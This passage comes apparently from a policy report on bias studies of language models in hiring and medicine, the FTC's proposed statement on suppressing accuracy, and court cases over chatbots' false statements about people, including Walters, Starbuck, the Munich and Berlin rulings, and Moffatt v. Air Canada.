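The theorems apply when groups differ in their base rates. Most experiments on bias in language models avoid that complication by giving the model the same case several times and changing only the person's identity. These experiments test for disparate treatment. Any systematic difference they find is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, unless the trait is itself relevant, as age or sex can be in medicine.

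An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The résumés had randomly assigned names that signalled race and sex. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a plausible cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

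In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling language models not to discriminate removed most of the bias in a simple test. When the researchers added realistic detail, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective, the gap in interview rates reached 12% in some settings, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Both experiments found a bias in favour of women, but their results for Black men conflict and they used different models, prompts and tasks, so neither establishes which race language models generally favour. A vendor would have to test the particular model with the instructions that an employer will use.

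Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias. They located the patterns in a model's internal activity that represent race and sex and neutralised them while the model was reading a résumé. The gap usually fell below 1%. The models' general performance hardly changed, as one would expect when the résumés are identical.

Human recruiters discriminate too. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applications with distinctively Black names were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a response. An and colleagues found effects of about the same size, although they measured simulated hiring decisions rather than responses from employers.

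Human review does not necessarily correct a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among job candidates, and some of these people received recommendations from a simulated AI system. People who worked alone, or with a system that showed no racial preference, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one race, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. For a legislature that relies on human review as a safeguard, this result is more worrying than a two-point gap in a model's scores.

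In medicine, the largest experiment found some much bigger effects. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions. One version gave no information about the patient's social identity, and the others varied race, income, housing, sexual orientation and similar traits. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended a mental-health assessment six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate. They also recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for patients described as rich than for the same patients described as poor.

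The physicians in that study supplied a standard of appropriate care but did not review the same 32 versions, so the comparison cannot show that patients would get more equal treatment from a doctor. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested in these experiments, and the effects may differ in size in current models.

### When correction raises accuracy, and when it lowers it

An employer cannot observe merit directly, so hiring tools learn from a stand-in, such as supervisors' ratings of past staff, and the stand-in may itself be unfair.

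In the example, suppose that supervisors have systematically underrated Group B. Forty of its 100 applicants could do the job, but only 20 of them count as capable under the ratings. The tool selects 16 of those 20 and four other applicants, of whom perhaps one is among the underrated. It has then selected 17 people who could do the job and rejected 23 who could. Judged by the ratings, the tool was right about 92 of the 100 applicants, but it was actually right about only 74.

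Now the employer finds a better measure of performance and retrains the tool, which then does as well for Group B as for Group A. It selects 40 people from Group B, 32 of them qualified, and judges 84 of the 100 correctly. Accuracy rises by ten points, and the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths test.

In the best-documented real case, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of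 automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost predictions were reasonably accurate, but the bias came from using cost to measure need.

Suppose instead that the ratings are sound and the base rates really are 50% and 20%. The tool makes the right decision about 172 of the 200 applicants. To pass the four-fifths test without changing its selections from Group A, the employer must select 40 people from Group B. The extra 20 must come from the 80 whom the tool rejected, and only four of those are qualified, so the employer can expect to gain one qualified worker and 19 unqualified ones. The number of right decisions falls to 154. If the employer instead selects only 25 people from Group A, the number falls slightly less, to about 157, but the employer turns away about 20 qualified people whom the tool had picked.

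The executive order has a point here, although "false results" is imprecise. The employer can interview more people with low scores without changing any scores, which makes the selection worse but doesn't make any statement false. The output would be false only if the developer raised the scores, so that an applicant with a 5% chance of being qualified appeared to have an 80% chance.

The size of the loss in practice depends on the target and the data. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used Broward County records to estimate the effect of requiring judges to detain the same proportion of Black and white defendants before trial. With the total number of detentions held constant, violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 9% or so. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found negligible losses in education,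 mental health, criminal justice and housing safety in *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*. They set a milder target, which was for the tool to find the same share of the people in need in each group, and met it by using separate cut-offs for different groups. The tool in the example already meets this target, at 80%.

An American employer may not copy that method with race or sex, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits setting different cut-off scores on employment tests by protected trait. Disparate-impact law does not require equal selection rates. The employer with sound ratings could defend the ratio of 0.4 by showing that the tool measures what the job requires, and would then lose only if the plaintiff produced a less discriminatory alternative. Such alternatives may be common. Black, Koepke and colleagues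 (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can usually build many models of about equal accuracy for the same task, often with different effects on groups.

The order's argument is stronger as a claim about incentives. Validating a tool is expensive and a lawsuit is worse, so a cautious employer may quietly adjust the numbers until the ratio looks safe, regardless of the effect on accuracy. This is plausible, but neither the order nor the Justice Department's opinion establishes how often it happens.

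The harder practical problem is telling the two situations apart. An employer who looks only at the ratings sees 50 qualified applicants in one group and 20 in the other, whether the cause is prejudice among supervisors or a real difference in preparation. Bommasani and colleagues could not distinguish the two causes at pymetrics either. Employers would have to find out which cause applies if the law required them to validate the measure of merit, but not if it only required them to hit a given ratio.

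### Generated text and political bias

The executive order's phrase fits generated text and images better than it fits hiring scores. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Google's attempt to avoid bias had produced historical falsehoods, but no law against discrimination had required the change.

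Adjustments of that kind can also correct an error. When Bloomberg's reporters asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of judges in 2023, about 3% of the people shown were women, compared with 34% of American judges. A developer who raised that figure would make the output more representative of real judges. Many changes to generated text involve no factual claim, as when a chatbot declines to tell an ethnic joke. But if a user asks for crime statistics by ethnic group and a model adjusted to avoid offence misreports them, the output is false.

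Laws on biased decisions seldom cover AI answers to ordinary questions about history or crime. Colorado's original act did not, because it concerned systems that make or substantially influence consequential decisions such as hiring and lending.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "bias". The executive order is directed against "ideological bias", meaning political bias, and treats measures against discrimination as a source of it. There is evidence of political bias. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked some 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On most questions, respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

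That study measures how slanted answers seem to readers. Perceived slant is a poor test of whether a model is suppressing the truth, because readers may see slant in a correct answer and none in a wrong one. It also can't show whether a hiring tool is fair, since a model could give left-leaning answers in conversation and still mark down Black men's résumés.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

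The December order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain within 90 days when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The deadline passed in March without a statement. On 1 July 2026 the commission published a proposal by a 2–0 vote, and it took comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). No final version had appeared by early December. Moriarty (2026) analyses the proposal in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

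The FTC reasons that companies sell AI systems as tools for solving users' problems, so users reasonably expect the systems to aim for accurate answers. On this view, a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this even to a company that steers outputs to obey a state law, and names Colorado's. According to *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026), chatbots trained to avoid discriminatory responses could break the rule.

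The FTC's proposed policy statement is narrower than its title suggests. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, the proposal does not treat hallucinations as violations in themselves. It covers only deliberate design choices, so it would not apply to a model that invents a criminal record by accident but could apply to one tuned to avoid a disparate impact.

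The other limit is that a company can avoid the charge by disclosing what it has done in a clear and prominent notice, though boilerplate is unlikely to suffice. Moriarty concludes from this that a company may make its chatbot as left-wing as it likes, provided it does not claim or imply otherwise. Moriarty also concludes that a state anti-bias law and the FTC's rules do not truly conflict, since a company can obey both by disclosing what it does, and that there is therefore little basis for the claim that federal law displaces the state one. The commission writes that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with the FTC Act but, as Moriarty notes, does not say that any particular state law does so.

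The theory has another problem when applied to hiring tools. The user the FTC wants to protect is the employer who bought the software, and a vendor that advertises its bias testing has already told the employer about that testing. The analysis omits the rejected applicant, who is not a customer.

In August the FTC also announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. It was the latest of several agencies to stop doing so, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that such claims impose liability without evidence of intent and push businesses "to make race-based decisions in order to avoid liability". The commission will still pursue disparate treatment in lending.

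The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that bias is "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs", because models learn from records shaped by discrimination. They also point out that the FTC cited no documented case in which a company deceived a consumer by complying with a civil-rights or state AI law. They add that, under the FTC's theory, a company might commit deception by fixing a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and denies Black applicants in similar circumstances.

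The example is good but easy, because treating applicants alike does not reduce accuracy if they really are similarly situated. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) says more broadly that testing and debiasing make systems "more accurate, not less". That is true of a tool built on a biased measure of merit, as the hospital software was, but not of every correction, as the arithmetic for sound ratings and unequal base rates shows. Testing itself cannot make a tool less accurate, and it is the only way for an employer to learn which of the two situations it is in.

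Noble and Tsukayama (2026) raise a separate, free-speech objection in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". An agency that punishes ideological steering has to decide which answers are unsteered. That is easy enough for a question about a date or a dose, but most of the political questions on which people accuse chatbots of slant have no agreed answer to compare with.

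The two sides also dispute whether users trust AI in the way the theory requires. The FTC relied on a news report about a study by Anthropic in which 91% of users did not fact-check what the company's model told them. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the study could measure only 11 of 24 relevant behaviours, and so would have missed anyone who checked an answer outside the chat. It also cites a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026 in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. But the poll does not refute the FTC, because a user may expect a chatbot to make mistakes and still assume that its developer was trying to make it accurate.

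## Who is liable when a model makes a false statement?

The FTC's theory would protect users whose AI system misled them about its aims. It would not help someone like Ashley MacIsaac, who was not the user and whose complaint was that the summary was false. People in his position mostly rely on defamation law, which courts developed for human speakers. An American claimant has to prove, roughly, that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about the claimant to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the claimant suffered harm. Each element is awkward to apply to a language model. The main rulings so far come from trial courts, and some are provisional.

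### What the reader understood

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia over an answer ChatGPT gave to one journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he supplied. After further requests, it produced a summary accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, although Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious. He found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it, the ABA Journal reported.

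In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. She gave three independent reasons, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a review by the law firm Haynes Boone. One was that the answer did not assert a fact, given who was reading it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her conclusion that "a reasonable user like Riehl" would not have believed the output was stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT invented things. More specifically, ChatGPT's replies had also just warned him that it could not reach the complaint and had no information about the period in which it was filed, according to AEI, a think tank.

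How far the ruling extends depends on which of these facts mattered. Benesch, another law firm, reads it broadly to mean that no reasonable reader would take ChatGPT's outputs as assertions of fact, because OpenAI warns users that they may be inaccurate. On that reading almost nobody could sue, since the major chatbots all carry such a warning. But the phrase "a reasonable user like Riehl" suggests a narrower ruling, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives Riehl's admitted disbelief as a ground for the decision alongside the disclaimers. The narrower ruling may not cover a case like MacIsaac's, where the people who cancelled his concert evidently believed what they had read.

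Disbelief may also matter less in other states. In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) held that a claimant need not prove that the recipient believed the statement. It is enough that a third party would understand it as defamatory.

### Proving that anyone else saw it

In defamation law, a chatbot's answer does not count as published if only its subject has read it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen and Martin Bernklau each found a false accusation by asking a chatbot about himself. In an American court, each would have to show that somebody else had received one too. That can be hard to prove because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and usually only that person and the company have a record of it. A newspaper prints the same words for every reader, so anyone can produce a copy.

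Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products, including false statements that women had accused him of rape, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google argued that he had not identified who received the statements. It does not contend that any of them are true.

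Starbuck named his children and colleagues as recipients, and described two strangers who had asked him about claims of this kind. He also cited an answer from Google's AI which, he alleges, stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not reasonably ask a court to believe this answer when the rest of his complaint was about how unreliable the AI's answers were.

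Google is probably right about the figure. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so asking it for such a count is likely to produce a hallucination. But Judge Adams did not have to decide whether the figure was correct. When a defendant asks a Delaware court to dismiss a case early, the court accepts the complaint's factual allegations and draws reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour. It lets the case proceed if success is possible, even if it is not probable, which is a lower standard than federal courts apply. On 24 July 2026 the judge let the whole case proceed, but noted that Starbuck may find publication hard to prove later. The best evidence would be Google's logs, if they exist, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

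The ruling therefore does not establish that Google defamed anybody, or even that a model's output can be defamatory. Google assumed the second point for the purposes of its motion, and the judge expressly took no position on it.

### Fault when nobody chose the words

American law requires more fault when the claimant is a public figure. Under the rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must prove "actual malice", which despite its name means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. A private individual generally has to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

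Nobody at OpenAI knew what ChatGPT would tell Riehl. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent merely by releasing a product it knew would make things up. Judge Cason answered that this would be strict liability, or liability regardless of care, and that no developer could operate a large language model under such a rule. Walters had also produced no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI's precautions were "industry-leading". Eric Goldman's blog points out that a test based on industry practice favors OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice, over smaller rivals.

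A better-prepared claimant could have said more about the developer's care. Research on hallucination suggests asking whether the developer trained the model to abstain when asked about people its training text barely mentions, and whether a product that searches the web checks its finished summary against the pages it cites. Negligence is much easier to argue when such a check would have caught the error than when the model misstates a birthday that appeared once in a trillion words of training text.

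Starbuck relies instead on notice. He complained publicly about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in December 2023. In February 2024, a Google employee who had corresponded with him wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on or about 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 outputs date from 14 August or later. Judge Adams considered it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods, that they reached the people responsible, and that those people did nothing. Neither side had given the court the letters, so their contents have not been established. The complaint also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like Starbuck. The judge would not disregard this allegation before the parties had exchanged evidence, but it has the same weakness as the count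 of users.

Even a detailed letter might not prove that Google knew the next accusation was false, because the accusations kept changing. On 20 August the output was about the Capitol riot, on 9 October about a conviction for assault in 2001, and on 17 October about the shooting. If notice covers only the accusation that the victim has reported, he has to report each new one. If it covers the model's tendency to invent crimes about him, Google would have had to do something broader, such as blocking claims about criminal conduct in answers that mention his name. The Delaware decision does not settle which interpretation is correct.

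A pending Illinois case may raise the question more simply, because the alleged falsehood stayed much the same. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene then amended his complaint to allege that an overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026, long after he had told Google it was wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

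### Harm

Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, which was the third reason he lost. American courts sometimes presume damage from a serious accusation, such as one of a crime, but on a matter of public concern they do so only if the claimant proves actual malice. Google argued that Starbuck's case falls under the law of Tennessee, where he lives and where courts never presume damage from defamation. Judge Adams found that this did not matter, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family.

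Harm is harder to prove for a private person whose prospective landlord or employer reads a false answer and chooses somebody else without explanation. A business may have cancelled orders as evidence. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that customers backed out as a result. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have readers who believed the statement and a measurable loss, both of which Walters lacked. It may also need to prove only negligence if the court decides that a regional installer is not a public figure.

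### The Munich judgment

German courts have focused instead on whether the words in an AI summary count as the company's own statements. A claimant who asks a German court only to stop a false statement, and not for compensation, does not have to prove fault, so it doesn't matter what anyone at Google knew or intended.

Two related publishing companies obtained such an order from Munich Regional Court I (2026) on 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26. Someone searching for one company's name with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, had received an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, connected it with firms to which it had no link, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. The court prohibited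 Google from repeating eight groups of claims about one company and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Under long-standing German law, a search engine that lists links to other people's pages has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation, whereas a publisher is directly liable for its own content. Google argued that an AI Overview is a way of displaying search results. The court disagreed because the overview answered the query in new wording, arranged the material under headings that appeared in none of the sources and, most importantly, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. It held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms.

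The court also explained why AI Overviews should not receive the leniency given to search engines. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had spared search engines a general duty to check content because the internet would be unusable without them and because they cannot investigate pages written by strangers. Neither reason applies to an AI Overview, since links already make the internet usable and Google can compare its own summary with its source pages without contacting anyone.

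Google's other defence was that informed users know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links to check. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would have refuted it. German press law already protects people against misleading headlines because many readers see only the front page, and an AI Overview is just as easy to understand without its sources. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people generally regarded it as unreliable and had to check every link. This is a strong point against Google, which offered the summary as an answer but argued that nobody should have relied on it.

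Finally, the court reasoned that the publishers could be left without a remedy. They could not sue the websites, because no website had made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, and this falsehood became apparent only after some inquiry, they would have had no remedy against Google either. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only once a victim complains, because these publishers had complained. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February, and when Google replied that it could not process the email, they used its online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February.

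The court classed the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion rather than a factual claim. German law protects opinions even when they are unreasonable, but this one lost that protection because it rested on a connection that did not exist. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, reasoning that an algorithm had generated the opinion and no person held it.

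The order is provisional. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google said it would appeal. The dispute could also go to full proceedings.

### The Berlin judgment

Four days after the Munich decision, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled in Google's favour in case 52 O 62/26. A perfume company had complained about AI-generated answers to people who asked for "scent twins", cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The answers named its brands, listed the imitations and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks in advertising.

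Under EU trademark law, a business infringes a mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The Berlin court held that Google met neither condition. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI answer as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. Google did not sell perfume, and nothing suggested that it favoured sellers who bought its advertisements.

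The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* says the ruling contradicts the Munich decision. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) considers the two decisions compatible, which is correct as far as their results go. An AI answer can be Google's own statement, as in the Munich case about a publisher, without being Google's advertisement, which was the issue in the Berlin case about perfume. The facts also differed, because the perfume answers largely matched the pages they linked to, while the Munich overview included accusations found on none of its linked pages.

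The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Munich judges held that only Google influences what its system produces, while the Berlin judges held that the content depends only on which information published by others fits the query, and that Google does not adopt that content as its own. The Berlin description fits an accurate summary but not a hallucination, because nobody else published the invented part.

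Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that a Hamburg court has applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and that an appeals court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The federal court may therefore soon have to address part of the liability question. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the summary in question was not false.

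### Section 230

In the United States, whether a company can rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also depends on whose words the model's statements are. This 1996 law is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a website over what its users post. It provides that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

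The protection therefore depends on someone else having provided the words. When Google shows an extract from a web page, the page's author provided them. But if a model produces an accusation that isn't on any web page, it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. A developer could argue that the information came from the user's prompt and the people who wrote the training text, and that the model merely processed it. But Riehl's prompt did not accuse Walters of anything, and neither did the lawsuit he asked about.

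In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Applied to AI, that test would probably protect an accurate summary of a false newspaper article, because the newspaper supplied the falsehood, but probably not a claim the model invented. In an American court, MacIsaac's case would have fallen between the two. By his account, the summary linked articles about another man to him, and that contribution made it defamatory.

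Other signs suggest that Section 230 immunity may not apply. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material and so is not protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. None of these remarks binds a court, and neither Walters nor Starbuck settles the question. Judge Cason decided Walters, the Georgia case, on other grounds, and Google's motion in Starbuck, the Delaware case, raised only publication, actual malice and damages. A ruling that Section 230 does apply would end a case like Starbuck's regardless of the evidence about notice or harm.

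### When the reader is the victim

False answers can also harm the person who asked. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

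Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. He claimed negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that harms someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including fees and interest.

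*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, but it shows that a claim like Moffatt's is much easier to bring than one for defamation. The victim has the answer on his own screen, and buying the ticket proves he believed it. The tribunal also held the deployer responsible without having to determine who had built the chatbot. It reached much the same conclusion about links as the Munich court did two years later.

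A reader with no such relationship to the company has a weaker claim. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to verify what its authors wrote. A chatbot's developer might cite that decision if a user followed bad advice about mushrooms. The user would reply that the publisher had printed another person's words, while no other person wrote the chatbot's answer.

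### Should a disclaimer protect the company?

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win in Georgia. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters, who brought the case, had called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. Google wanted to use its own disclaimers in Delaware, but Judge Adams refused to consider them yet because the court had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them.

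A standing disclaimer can protect the person who reads it, and there is a reasonable case for letting a company rely on one against its own user. But the subject of a defamatory answer never saw the disclaimer or agreed to it, so it helps that person only if it stops others from believing the answer. A notice attached to every answer doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes Google's notice that AI responses may include mistakes as appearing in small grey type at the end of the overview. The firm doubts that the notice would be enough to change the outcome in Munich.

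AEI defends the Georgia ruling, arguing that it encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. That is true if courts give credit only for specific warnings placed next to the doubtful claim. Riehl received such warnings when ChatGPT told him it could not open his document, which gave him a reason to distrust the summary that followed. Under that standard, developers would have a legal reason to make their models express uncertainty, which most benchmarks still do not reward. They would not have that reason if courts accepted a one-line disclaimer in grey type.

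The main objection to holding companies liable is that they will respond by withholding useful answers. TCI Rechtsanwälte observe that the safest course for Google would be to stop its AI from making any negative statement about a company or a person. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a fraud would then learn nothing. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search products will stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. Companies do have an incentive to withhold answers, because they gain little from any one answer and could pay heavily for a false one, but how strongly they will respond to it is not yet known.

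The Munich case provides some evidence for the other side. After the publishers complained, searches for the same words produced new overviews that included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. These were more useful than either the original answer or no answer. German law also generally requires companies to tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones, so it does not require AI summaries to omit real misconduct. When a summary does leave something out, the ordinary search results still appear below it.

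This reply is less convincing when the sources are doubtful. Some of the prohibited claims, such as the claim that the publisher demanded payment from customers who had already paid, may have come from online reviews. The court held that Google had to prove these claims true because they were damaging, and that anonymous reviews were not proof. Google can check whether a summary matches a review, but it has no practical way to find out whether the reviewer told the truth. It could attribute complaints to the reviewers instead of asserting them as fact. The court did object that the overview had stated them in its own words, but it is uncertain whether attribution would have been enough. If not, Google's safest response would be to leave customer complaints out of its summaries, including accurate ones.

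## What can regulators require about false outputs before harm occurs?

The claimants in Georgia, Delaware and Munich went to court after a model had already made false statements about them. A regulator can act earlier, but it needs something specific to inspect. It can't read every answer a chatbot gives, and no general-purpose chatbot could obey an order never to be wrong, because some errors about rare facts are unavoidable. Existing laws cover narrower matters: a company's claims about accuracy, statements about identifiable people, performance in high-stakes uses, the conduct of professionals, and the sale of products such as medical devices.

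### Claims about accuracy

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product. The state's attorney general investigated under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which covers misleading claims about any product, and found the figure "likely inaccurate". The two sides settled in September 2024.

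Such a claim would have been very hard to prove by random sampling. If the rate means severe errors per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had generated enough summaries for such a sample, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but at five minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours.

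The rate also depends on which errors count as severe. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces used its own classification and pointed out that the industry had no common one for hospital summaries. The settlement addresses this problem by requiring Pieces, for five years, to explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, or, as Kelley Drye notes, to have a third party substantiate it. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and the kinds of data behind it. The company paid no fine, although the statute allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, and the settlement did not resolve who was right.

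At the federal level, the FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Independent testing strengthened its case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The tests found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). A coin toss would average 50%. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, prohibits Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

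Workado is the only AI case reviewed in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) that depended on a measured error rate. Most of the others involved earnings that customers never received or features that did not exist. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had marketed an AI service as choosing advertisements based on people's conversations near their devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of resold email lists.

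The main weakness of these laws is that a company can avoid them by claiming less about its product. DiResta explains that wrong outputs alone do not violate the FTC Act, but misrepresenting how likely they are may violate it. A developer that publishes no error rate faces little legal risk. Strict enforcement could even lead developers to replace their error rates with a general warning that AI can make mistakes, and a hospital choosing between products would then know less about how accurate each one is.

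The FTC has also become more reluctant to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone, or that it had reason to know its users would. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had warned in his dissent from the order that holding toolmakers responsible in this way "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

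### Statements about identifiable people

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. Whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. The rule covers minor errors, such as a wrong birthday, as well as serious ones, such as a false accusation of murder. Unlike American defamation law, it does not require the person described to prove fault, damage or publication to anyone else.

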